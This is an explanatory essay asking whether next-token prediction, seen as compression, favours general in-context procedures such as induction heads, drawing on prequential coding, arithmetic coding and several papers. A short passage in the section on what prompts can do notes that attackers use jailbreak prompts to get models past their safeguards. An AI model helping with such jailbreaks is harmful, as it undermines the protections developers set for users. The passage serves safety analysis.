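# In-context learning as compression: whether next-token prediction favours general rules such as induction heads

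## What the hypothesis claims and the terms it uses

In-context learning is when a language model gets better at prediction, or at a task, using only information in its input, while its weights stay fixed. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate it with the prompt "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A language model will tend to continue with "sat on the mat", because those words followed "The cat" earlier in the prompt. Sentences about cats sitting are common in English, so this continuation could also come from the training data. But models can also complete repeated strings of random tokens, where the answer could only have come from the prompt.

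One explanation of in-context learning starts from data compression. It holds that a model that has to predict enormous amounts of text does best with short procedures it can reuse everywhere, such as "find the last time this word came up and repeat what came next." The explanation depends on several separate claims, some much better supported than others, and stating them exactly requires defining some terms.

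### Prediction, loss and two senses of in-context learning

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is trained on next-token prediction, in which it uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, stress that this simple objective does not determine how a model meets it. A model could count which words tend to follow which, or it could do more elaborate computation.

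The training procedure scores each prediction with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with probability 0.5 costs 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or exactly 1 bit in base 2. A token with probability 0.01 costs 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits. For a text of T tokens the loss is the average

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

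and training adjusts the model's parameters so that this average falls. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that fix what the network computes. After training they stay put, so any later gain has to come from the text in front of the model.

Researchers use the term "in-context learning" in a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, it means that a model's loss falls with position in a text, because later tokens have more context before them and are easier to predict. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measures this as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The first 50 tokens usually establish basic facts such as the language and the type of document, so the measure leaves out the easy early gains. The paper acknowledges that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary but reports that other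 choices lead to the same conclusions. In its models with more than one layer, the gap settled at roughly 0.4 nats early in training, so the models gave the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

In the narrower sense, in-context learning means few-shot learning, where the prompt holds worked examples of a task, such as a few English words with their French translations, and the model must answer a new case. This sense drew wide attention with GPT-3 and is still the one most people mean. Even here, "learning" may be too strong a word. A model that translates "cheese" after three examples must have picked up its French during training, and the examples may only have indicated which task to perform. Olsson and colleagues note that it is still disputed whether the model learns a new ability from the prompt or locates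 one it already has.

The score averages over everything from punctuation to plot, so it cannot isolate any one behaviour. A few-shot test can, but its result depends on which task the tester picked. Most of Olsson and colleagues' evidence concerns the score, and they offer only a handful of examples for few-shot tasks, so their evidence about the score should not be taken as proof about few-shot learning.

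### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the architecture around a residual stream. For every token position the network keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which begins as a code for the token itself. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it:

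vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so later layers can use information that earlier layers added.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) in each layer transforms every position separately. Attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer, move information between positions. A head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position and a "key" from the vector at each position it can look back to. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that position receives, and the shares sum to one. The head then adds to the current vector a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by the shares. Since only the heads move information between positions, anything a transformer takes from earlier in its prompt has to pass through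 at least one of them, which is why mechanical explanations of in-context learning start with heads.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and the two heads form the induction circuit. A circuit is any set of components and connections that together carry out a computation.

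To find out what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, meaning they disable it and measure how the model's performance changes. The results can be hard to interpret, because a model's in-context learning score can rise even as the model gets worse. When Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in small models without MLPs, removing induction heads destroyed almost all of the in-context learning, as they expected, but removing most other heads raised the score. They suggest that a damaged model gets worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens that context can help it predict.

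### The four claims

With these terms the hypothesis reads as follows.

1. Lowering prediction loss amounts to compressing text.
2. Text contains repetition and compositional structure (small parts that combine by rules into larger ones), which a compressor can exploit.
3. Training therefore finds short general procedures, and not only stored answers.
4. Those procedures, induction heads first among them, produce in-context learning.

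Different people argue for different parts of this hypothesis, but the first claim is almost just arithmetic. A token to which the model gave probability p takes −log2 p bits to transmit (its code length), so a lower loss means a shorter message. This calculation leaves out the bits needed to describe the model itself, which prequential coding accounts for by fitting each predictor only to the items already sent.

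The claim about the structure of text is more of an open empirical question. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) credit Hahn and Goyal with the idea that compositional structure in the training data may be a key factor in the emergence of in-context learning. They also list other candidates, including the diversity of tasks in the data and "burstiness", the tendency of an item to appear in clusters. They caution that most of the findings come from fairly simple settings, and that researchers still need to check which of these properties large text collections have.

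Beckmann and Queloz argue that training can produce a general procedure. Their main evidence is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, starts to answer new cases correctly. The best-studied instance is a small transformer that learned addition on a clock face. The network's complexity typically drops with this switch, by measures such as description length, the number of bits needed to specify the network. Beckmann and Queloz think that memorising continues after the switch, and that crude heuristics and general circuits coexist in the same model.

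Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in models of every size. They call their evidence strong and causal for small models built only from attention layers, but medium and correlational for large models, because they had no ablations of their full-scale models.

Evidence for one of these claims does not by itself support the next. For example, a program that counts how often each word follows each pair of words predicts text better than guessing does, so it compresses text by exploiting repetition in the language. But it stores only a table of counts, with no general procedure, and after the counting ends, the table stays the same whatever the prompt.

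The clock-addition network fails at a later step in the chain. It replaced a memorised table with a compact rule, but the rule sits in the weights and handles every sum in the same way, without learning anything from context. The researchers also saw the switch consistently only when they used weight decay, a penalty on large weights added to the prediction loss, so the experiment does not show that prediction alone produced the compact solution.

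Induction heads might form because attention layers make them easy to build, so their importance does not show that compression explains them. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer transformers, which cannot normally form induction heads, gained in-context learning after a small change to the architecture that let a single layer form them. The training task was next-token prediction in both versions. This is good evidence that induction heads matter, but it does not show whether they form because the rule they implement is short or because this architecture makes them easy to build.

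### What "program-like" means

Here, a procedure is program-like if it works whatever tokens fill its slots. Olsson and colleagues write the rule of an induction head as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and note that A and B can be anything. Beckmann and Queloz give an example with names. A model might complete "Michael" with "Jordan" because it has stored that the two often go together, whereas an induction head does so because "Jordan" followed "Michael" earlier in the text. In a text about Michael Faraday, the same head would supply "Faraday".

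Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the induction-head circuit to a variable in a conventional program. The circuit saves the identity of the preceding token in a reserved part of the residual stream, where a head in a later layer can look it up. The saving step is the same for every token, just as a line of code that stores a value in x works the same way whatever the value is. They also mention RASP, a programming language whose programs can be compiled into transformer weights. This shows that the architecture can implement such procedures, but not that training on text produces them.

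A copying rule could be a more compact way to predict tokens than a table of which token follows which. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and the table needs an entry for every pair it is to predict. The copying rule needs no entries, and it covers pairs that never occurred in the training data. The rule fits in one English sentence, but the hypothesis requires something stronger, that a network can implement it with few parameters. How many parameters a real network uses for it is harder to say.

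Actual heads meet the standard to varying degrees. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum, including a clear group of heads that copy far more reliably than chance, and they allow that some heads may specialise in certain kinds of token. In ordinary prose, the literal rule also soon fails to give a single answer. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure in-context in Large Language Models*, tried a text that mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then returns to the Alamo and breaks off after "San". "Copy what followed San" has two answers here. In a version of the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, an induction head in an early layer split its attention roughly evenly between the two cities, while one in a later layer favoured Antonio. The later head still copies, but it depends on the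 surrounding context to choose what to copy.

Other groups have described induction heads that work on units other than single tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe heads that copy whole words or names made of several tokens, and argue that these may matter more broadly for in-context learning than heads that copy token by token. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports "symbolic induction heads", which predict the next abstract variable in a pattern and are different from the standard induction heads. These findings fit the general idea of the hypothesis, but they broaden the term "induction head". If every head that continues a pattern counts as one, the claim that induction heads produce in-context learning becomes almost impossible to refute. Olsson and colleagues avoided this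 by defining induction heads narrowly, by whether they copy repeated random tokens, and only then asking what else the same heads do.

### Predicting what a prompt can do

How in-context learning works matters for safety because a prompt can change what a model does without changing its weights. Anwar and colleagues describe in-context learning as a black box and list it among 18 foundational challenges for making language models safe. People use it to steer models towards wanted behaviour and to build agents, and attackers use it for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Unless developers know how it works, they cannot predict with much confidence what a new prompt might make a model do after release. If in-context learning retrieves patterns close to the training data, then knowing the data would reveal much of the risk. If it uses procedures that accept any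 content, a prompt could produce behaviour that no training text contains, and it would be more useful to know which procedures the model has. In the extreme case, every behaviour would have some prompt that produces it, and no amount of safety training could rule out jailbreaks. Anwar and colleagues cite a proof by Petrov and colleagues that a fairly small transformer can approximate any continuous function if given the right prompt. The proof uses hand-set weights and unrealistically long prompts, and nobody yet knows whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

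## How next-token prediction amounts to compression

Of the four claims, the claim that lower prediction loss means better compression has the firmest support, because arithmetic coding, a method that uses predictions to compress data, has existed since the 1970s. It works with any predictor that gives a probability for each possible next symbol, and the compressed file is almost exactly as long as the predictor's total loss in bits.

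### From probabilities to a file

Arithmetic coding represents a message as an interval of numbers between 0 and 1. The sender starts with the full interval and divides it into one piece for each possible first symbol, making each piece as wide as the predictor's probability for that symbol. The sender keeps the piece for the actual first symbol, divides it in proportion to the predictor's new probabilities for the next symbol, and repeats this until the message ends. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the actual symbols.

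To transmit the message, the sender writes out enough binary digits to mark a spot inside the last interval. Each digit halves the range, so an interval of width w takes about −log2 w digits. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, which gives

file length ≈ −log2 p(x₁) − log2 p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log2 p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The length of the encoded message is the predictor's cross-entropy loss in bits, summed over the symbols instead of averaged, plus less than two bits for rounding, however long the message is. To decode it, the receiver runs the same predictor, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into the same pieces, and reads off the first symbol from the piece that contains the transmitted number. Feeding that symbol back into the predictor gives the pieces for the second symbol, and so on.

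Suppose the message is a series of coin tosses, and both sides agree to estimate the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). The estimate is 1/2 before the first toss, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. If the coin lands heads eight times in a row, the interval shrinks from a width of 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and finally 1/9, so the message costs log2 9, or about 3.2 bits. A code that assumes a fair coin spends 8. The first head costs a full bit and the eighth only 0.17, because by then the predictor expects it. (The actual file has four digits, since nobody can send a fifth of a bit.)

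The same predictor does worse than the fair-coin code on a balanced series. Four heads and four tails, in any order, take log2 630, or about 9.3 bits, to encode. No lossless code can shorten every possible message, so a code that uses fewer bits for regular sequences must use more for others.

### A text model that compresses images

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out that standard language-model training already optimises for maximum compression. They measured how much trained models could compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces and had each model compress every piece separately, with its weights fixed. Their largest model was Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. For comparison, they ran standard compression programs and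 small transformers that they had trained only on Wikipedia.

The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original size. The two standard programs, gzip and LZMA2, could use the uncut data, which helps them.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
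| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla also beat the formats that engineers designed for these kinds of data. PNG reduced the images to 58.5% and FLAC reduced the speech to 30.9%. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech, but the ranking is the same.)

The image and speech results show in-context learning in the broad sense, measured in bits. Chinchilla's developers trained it on web text, books and code, so it is unlikely to have stored these images or recordings. It had to infer the statistics of the bytes from each piece, and its compression improved as it got further into the piece. The small transformer learned Wikipedia well but did not adapt to the images in this way, so its "compressed" images came out more than twice as large as the originals. The text result is harder to interpret because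 Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, and some of the 8.3% may reflect text it had seen before.

The last column includes the size of the model's weights, because a receiver who does not already have Chinchilla cannot decode anything. The weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending them along with one gigabyte of text makes the total 140 times the size of the original. Delétang and colleagues estimate that a model of this kind would need terabytes of data before it saved anything overall. Their small transformers showed the trade-off directly. Each size of dataset had a best size of model, beyond which extra parameters added more to the total size than they saved.

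### Two ways to pay for the model

Counting the weights this way is a two-part code. The sender first transmits a model and then the data encoded with it, at a total cost of

L(model) + L(data | model)

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that minimises the combined length of the model's description and the data encoded using the model. A more complicated model is better only if it shortens the encoded data by more than it lengthens the model's description.

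Two-part codes waste bits. In the coin example, suppose both sides agree on nine possible biases, from 0/8 to 8/8. Naming one takes log2 9 bits, about 3.2. If all eight tosses are heads, the sender names 8/8 and the tosses need no further bits, so the total matches the adaptive code. For four heads and four tails, the sender names 4/8 and then uses one bit per toss, for a total of 11.2 bits, compared with 9.3 for the adaptive code. The second part is wasteful because, after the sender names 4/8, the code still reserves room for series with three or six heads, which the sender would have described with a different bias.

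Neural networks add the problem of choosing a code for the weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the sender has to round the weights to some precision, and that the choice of precision affects the balance between the two terms.

Prequential coding avoids both problems by never sending a model. The adaptive coin code is an example. It encodes each toss with a predictor fitted only to the earlier tosses, so the receiver can fit the same predictor itself. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes the same procedure for a whole training run. The compressed file begins with the training program, and sender and receiver start from the same initial weights. The sender encodes the first batch of text with the untrained network, and the receiver decodes it. Both then take the same training step on that batch, so they have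 identical, slightly better networks for encoding the second batch.

The file's length is the length of the training program plus the total loss on all batches, each measured just before the network trained on it. For a run that goes through its data once, the total loss is the area under the training loss curve. A training program is tiny next to 140 gigabytes of weights, so prequential coding makes the file much shorter for large networks. However, the receiver has to repeat the entire training run. Delétang and colleagues mention this alternative but did not use it, because it would have taken a great deal of computation with their models.

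### In-context learning as prequential coding

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, apply the same accounting inside the prompt. They begin with an ideal learner which, given a dataset D, picks the model p that minimises

K(p) − log2 p(D)

Here K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the model, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The sum is therefore the length of a two-part code that uses the shortest possible description of the model. The corresponding ideal for prediction is Solomonoff induction, which weights every program and gives shorter ones more weight. No algorithm can compute K(p), so no practical training method can minimise this sum directly.

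Prequential coding offers a way around K(p). Let T be a learning algorithm that takes the data so far and returns a fitted model. The code length of a dataset of N items is then

L_preq(D; T) = Σ −log2 p_T(d₁…dᵢ)(dᵢ₊₁), summed from i = 0 to N − 1

where p_T(d₁…dᵢ) is the model that T fits to the first i items. To get a short code, T has to predict new items well after seeing only a few. A learner that fits overcomplicated models pays for it early on, because a model that has fitted the noise in five data points will usually mispredict the sixth. This puts pressure on T to fit simple models, although nobody ever measures their complexity.

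Elmoznino and colleagues then match these parts to a transformer. The weights, which stay fixed while the transformer reads a prompt, are the learning algorithm T. The activations, the numbers the transformer computes as it reads, hold the fitted model. If a transformer predicted coin tosses, its weights would hold the rule "add one to the heads and two to the tosses", and its activations would hold the current estimate of the coin's bias.

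A model's loss summed over a sequence is the prequential code length of that sequence. Training lowers the average loss over many sequences from different tasks, so it searches for weights that work as a good learning algorithm across those tasks. For example, if the training sequences come from coins whose probabilities of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the predictor with the lowest expected loss uses the tosses so far to give the next toss a (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) probability of heads.

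Elmoznino and colleagues tested whether the objective has this effect by training small transformers on families of artificial tasks. In one family, the model had to infer a noisy linear function from examples, and in another, a mixture of sine waves. A third used the code-breaking game Mastermind, where the model saw guesses at a hidden eight-digit code and how many digits each guess got right.

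Their most informative control changed only the query, the input whose answer the model had to predict during training. The standard version used a new input, while the control used one already in the context and so minimised training error alone. A transformer could solve the control task by looking up the answer in the context, so in both versions the researchers made the network compress the context into a short summary before it received the query.

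The two versions did equally well on new inputs when contexts were long. When contexts were short, the standard version did better on all three families, with a larger lead on the harder ones. In some noisy regression tasks with 15 data points, the control networks fitted wiggly curves with high-degree terms, while the standard networks fitted smoother curves closer to the true function.

This is good evidence that predicting unseen items discourages overfitting in context. It is weaker evidence that it favours simplicity in general, because the true functions in these tests were simple and so were the functions the networks had trained on. A network trained on wiggly functions would presumably have learned to predict wiggly functions.

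The comparison with ordinary gradient descent needs similar caution. The researchers trained a network from random weights on each small dataset and compared it with the in-context learner. The in-context learner did better when data were scarce, even against gradient descent with various complexity penalties. But it had already been trained on many tasks from the same family, and the other networks had not, so some of its advantage must come from what it had learned about that family.

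With plenty of data, gradient descent matched the in-context learner on the regression tasks and outperformed it on Mastermind. The in-context learner was underfitting, meaning that it failed to use information in its context. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest two reasons. A transformer has far fewer activations than weights, so it has less room for a fitted model in context. It also fits that model in a single pass through its layers, while gradient descent can run for any number of steps.

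GPT-4 was also tested on Mastermind, with a description of the game and examples in the prompt. It predicted far worse than the small transformers trained on the game, and worse even than a baseline that ignored the guesses and predicted each label according to how often it had appeared so far. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may well do better. Still, the result shows that a model trained on next-token prediction at very large scale can remain a poor learner on a task unlike its training data.

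### What the identity leaves open

The loss exactly matches the prequential code length for every model trained on this loss, even one that learns nothing from its context. For example, if all the training coins are fair, the best predictor always gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the fitted model never changes as it sees more flips.

Compression does not require a neural network. Delétang and colleagues showed that any compressor can serve as a predictor, by giving each possible next symbol a probability that halves for every extra bit the compressor would need to include it. They used gzip this way to continue half-finished images, with noisy results. The equivalence between prediction and compression therefore applies to gzip, a table of word counts and a transformer with induction heads. We can use it to rank them by code length, but not to predict which of them training will produce.

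In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) think compressing text might recover the processes that generated it, including facts about the physical world. But a dataset can be compressed in many ways, which lead to different approximations of its regularities, and they admit that attributing real models of the world to language models takes a leap of faith.

The experiments on small models support this caution. Elmoznino and colleagues trained several architectures on the same objective and found that the best one depended on the task. On Mastermind, only a transformer without the forced summary did well. On sequences that imitate some statistical features of language, versions of Mamba, which carries a running state forward instead of using attention, did better than that transformer. Since the objective was the same, the differences must come from what each architecture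 can learn easily. The one-layer transformers raised the same difficulty for induction heads.

A second gap is the cost of the learner itself. A receiver who does not already have the learning algorithm T needs a description of it, so the full length of the message is

L_preq(D; T) + K(T)

and the loss contains only the first term. A network that had stored every training sequence word for word would have almost no loss on those sequences, and nothing in the loss would charge it for the storage.

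Elmoznino and colleagues reply that they train the learner T on many datasets at once, so it cannot do well by memorising one of them. This is reasonable when the tasks hold far more information than the weights can store. But in that case limited capacity prevents memorising, and the loss itself still does not penalise the learner's complexity. They list minimising that complexity as a direction for future work.

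### Compressing the corpus and compressing the prompt

The argument also conflates two kinds of compression. During training, gradient descent is the learning algorithm, and it fits the weights to the corpus. Within a single prompt, the weights act as the learning algorithm, and they fit the activations to the prompt. A model that has stored that "Jordan" often follows "Michael" saves bits wherever the name appears in the corpus, but it has not learned anything from the prompt. The hypothesis is about in-context learning, so it requires the second kind of compression, but either kind can produce a low loss on the corpus.

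Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, a preprint, put the two kinds on a common scale. They take some new data and ask how many bits it saves on a later question, first when the model reads the data in its prompt and then when fine-tuning (further training) writes the data into the weights. They prove that in both cases the average saving is

information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

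Prior repair is the gain from correcting the model's default expectations, such as which labels are possible and what format the answer takes. Decoding loss is how much worse the model's predictions are than its stored information would allow.

The formula helps explain why worked examples can help in few-shot learning even when their labels are random. Such examples carry no information about the right answer, but they still show the model the format and the range of labels. A drop in loss after a few examples therefore does not by itself show that the model has learned the task from them.

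Chlon and Huang also found that reading data in the prompt can be much less efficient than training on it. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted better after fine-tuning on the data than with all of it in the prompt. From the size of this difference, they calculate that GPT-2's predictions from the prompt were worse than the best possible ones by at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token.

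Loss falls on average as a text goes on, but that average can hide cases where extra context makes a prediction worse. In one test, a network predicted which points in space a chair filled. Given a basic set of measurements, its loss on one small feature of the chair was 4.99 bits per point. Adding eight patches of measurements that all missed the feature raised the loss to 9.06 bits, while a single patch that included the feature lowered it to 0.05.

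### Counting the bits a model has absorbed

If the total prequential code contains both the data and, implicitly, the trained model, it should be possible to find the model's length by encoding the same data again with the final model and subtracting the result from the total. The adaptive code used 3.2 bits for the eight heads. The final predictor gives heads a probability of 9/10, which would encode them in only 1.2 bits. The difference, about 2 bits, is the extra length the adaptive code needed because its early predictions did not yet reflect the coin's bias towards heads. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) identifies this quantity with the area under the curve and above its final level on a plot of loss against training.

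Yang and colleagues call the difference the prequential regret. Researchers had treated it informally as the length of the model since at least 2018, but every bit of a prequential code encodes data, and no part of the message is set aside for weights. It was therefore unclear what the regret was the length of. Yang and colleagues prove that, under one condition, the expected regret is at least as large as a particular description length of the trained weights. When training involves no randomness, that description length is on average

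−log2 P(trained weights | training inputs)

where P is the probability of ending up with those weights if the inputs stay the same and the labels vary as they naturally would.

This notion of length differs from the one in the hypothesis because weights count as short here if the training procedure was likely to produce them. If a procedure returned the same enormous network whatever the labels were, that network would count as zero bits long, even though it is not a short program.

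The theorem also requires the trained network to give its training labels at least as high a probability as someone could give them knowing only the final weights and how the training procedure behaves. This condition fails if the network fits its data badly, or if it has memorised the labels so thoroughly that they can almost be recovered from the weights. Nobody can check the condition directly for a realistic network.

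So the researchers instead tested a consequence of the theorem, that networks with lower regret should lose less accuracy on new data. They trained 540 image classifiers on the standard CIFAR-10 dataset and found a correlation of 0.92 between regret and the drop in performance from training images to new ones. For an earlier estimate of the information in the weights, the correlation was at most 0.25. On a second dataset, with 99 networks, the correlation with regret was also strong, except for three networks that had barely learned anything and had negative regret, which can't be interpreted as a length.

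These correlations are strong, but all the networks were image classifiers. The theorem is meant for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, and a language model cannot predict ordinary text that well because many different words could come next. Yang and colleagues leave transformers and language to future work, and they single out large-scale pretraining as a case that may strain their assumptions.

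Regret also counts memorised bits along with useful ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar quantity that subtracts the final model's loss on new data instead of its loss on the training data. For example, if 1,000 images have random labels from ten classes, encoding the labels one by one takes about 3,300 bits. A network that then memorises all the labels has a regret of about 3,300 bits, because its final training loss is near zero. The second measure is close to zero, because the labels of new images take as many bits to encode as before. This makes it more useful for distinguishing general rules from stored answers, though it too gives only a number of bits and doesn't identify the procedure they encode.

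### Structure that a limited learner can find

Kolmogorov complexity assumes a reader with unlimited computing time, which no network has. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for learners that have to stop. Among all programs that run within a fixed time limit, they take the program P that minimises

length of P + expected code length of the data under P

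The length of this best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computing time can use. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to such a learner. Random digits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a simple repeating pattern has little of either.

Experiments with cellular automata show why the time limit matters. A cellular automaton here is a row of black and white cells in which each cell repeatedly updates based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates. Each update rule is a table with eight entries, so all the rules are equally trivial by Kolmogorov's measure. But the models learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, the only one of the three with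 high epiplexity. So even when a short program generates the data, a network may not be able to find that program, or learn anything from training on the data.

A lower loss does not always mean more structure either. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final board position given first. A model can work out the position from the moves by following the rules. Predicting the moves from the position is harder, and models trained in that order had a higher loss. But they also absorbed more structure, as estimated by epiplexity, provided they had enough computing power to get beyond surface patterns.

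Those estimates are somewhat uncertain. The easiest one is again the area under the loss curve above its final level. Finzi and colleagues warn that it is not rigorous, because subtracting one upper bound from another need not give a bound. They also developed a stricter method, in which a student network learns from text generated by a teacher network, and the code records only the difference between their predictions. The simple estimate was usually several times larger than the strict one, but both ranked datasets in much the same order.

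Finzi and colleagues give induction heads as an example of the structure that data can leave in a model, a piece of program that the model can reuse on unrelated text. This is close to what the hypothesis claims, but epiplexity fits awkwardly with the idea that compression favours short programs. It typically grows with more data and computing power, because on a larger corpus a longer program can save more bits than its extra length adds. A copying rule shortens the total description by saving a little in a great many documents. A stored fact that takes 100 bits to describe also shortens it once the fact has saved more than 100 bits across the corpus, and epiplexity counts the bits of both in the same way.

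## Why text rewards a model that adapts to its context

Using the context saves bits only if it contains information that the model did not learn in training. In a large text collection it usually does, because the collection mixes many sources. Recipes, court judgments and novels use different words in different proportions, and most documents come from a single source. A model that infers the source from the context can predict the rest of the document better than one that relies on averages over the whole collection.

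### Two coins

Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Someone picks one of them at random, tosses it many times to make a sequence, and then picks again for the next sequence. Over many sequences, half of all tosses are heads. A predictor that ignores context can do no better than give heads a probability of 1/2, which costs 1 bit a toss. A predictor that somehow knew the coin would pay

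−0.9 log2 0.9 − 0.1 log2 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits a toss

Both coins are equally likely at first, so an adaptive predictor needs a full bit to encode the first toss. If that toss is heads, there is a 0.9 chance that the coin is biased towards heads, and the next toss will be heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The second toss therefore takes 0.68 bits on average, and the third takes 0.59. The predictor only has to track the number of heads minus the number of tails, because each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads-biased coin by nine.

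Not knowing at the start which coin is being tossed adds at most 1 bit in total, however long the sequence. The adaptive predictor assigns each sequence the average of its probabilities under the two coins. This average is at least half the probability under the right coin, and halving a probability adds 1 bit. A hundred tosses therefore take at most about 48 bits on average, compared with 100 for the predictor that ignores context.

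With N equally likely sources, the same argument gives a limit of log2 N bits, so identifying one source out of a million takes at most 20 bits. The model only has to identify the source once, so these bits add less per token as the document gets longer. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a bound of this form on in-context error, log(N)/τ, where τ is the context length.

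Information theorists call a process ergodic if the statistics of the whole process can be estimated from one long enough sequence. Each coin is ergodic by itself, but the mixture is non-ergodic because the share of heads in a single sequence settles at 90% or 10%, while the average across sequences is 50%.

### The loss at each position

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that in-context learning in the broad sense, a loss that falls with position, is an inevitable result of predicting the next token well. They split the training loss into one term for each position and show that

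expected loss at position t ≥ H(Xₜ | X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁)

The right-hand side is the average uncertainty about token t given all the tokens before it. A model that matches the true distribution reaches this limit at every position. If the process is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same wherever you start in the sequence, the limit cannot rise with t, because a predictor can always ignore the extra token of context.

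It is a little too strong to call a falling loss inevitable as the context grows, since the loss stays flat if every sequence comes from the same coin. If a 1 can never follow another 1, only the previous token helps prediction. The loss keeps falling only when tokens further back also help. It falls exponentially if the number of 1s between 0s must be even, and more slowly, roughly as a power law, if brackets have to match or if each sequence comes from a different coin. Ordinary text has nested structure and also comes from many sources, so a slow decline in loss does not show which of the two caused it.

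The researchers trained small transformers on these artificial processes, and the loss at each position moved towards the calculated curve during training. They also trained on larger sets of coins, with biases spaced evenly between 0 and 1. In the limit of many coins, the loss after t tosses exceeds that of a predictor given the coin's bias by about 1/(2t) nats, so the excess halves each time the context doubles. The total excess loss from having to identify the coin no longer has an upper limit, because a longer sequence always allows a finer estimate of the bias.

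These results hold on average over the sources but can differ for a particular source. When the networks trained on many coins were tested on a fair coin, their loss rose at first. After one head, the best predictor for the whole collection gives heads a probability of 2/3, which raises the expected loss on the next fair toss from 1 bit to 1.08. How well a model adapts to one source therefore depends on what other sources it was trained on.

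The experiment most relevant to induction heads used documents of filler words, each with either "Mr. Wonka" or "Mr. Dursley" scattered through it. Once a name had appeared, a trained two-layer transformer confidently predicted it after the next "Mr." Its training curves had the bump that Olsson and colleagues had linked to induction heads forming. But a recurrent network, which has no attention and carries a running summary from token to token, also improved abruptly and reached nearly the same loss at every position. Riechers and colleagues point out that recurrent networks cannot form induction heads. The same data rewarded both networks for adapting to context, but they must have done so by different mechanisms.

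The experiment also cannot distinguish a general copying rule from a stored one. With only two names, a network could learn a switch between "Wonka document" and "Dursley document" and predict just as well as one that copies. The two networks would differ on a prompt about Mr. Faraday, but no training sequence mentions him, so the training loss does not constrain what a network does there. Riechers and colleagues therefore limit their argument to contexts like those in training, which excludes repeated random tokens, the standard test for induction heads.

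### From documents to prompts

Few-shot prompts are also unlike most training documents. Hardly anyone writes a page that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". An earlier paper, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), tries to explain why models can answer such prompts anyway.

In their model, every document has a hidden concept that determines which tokens tend to follow which. Short biographies, for instance, usually go from name to nationality to occupation. A language model has to infer the concept to continue a document well, and it can do the same with a prompt:

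p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), summed over concepts

The prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma", which is unlikely in any biography and makes the concept harder to infer. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's answers still become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural jumps obscure. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet, and both the inputs and the answers help reveal the concept.

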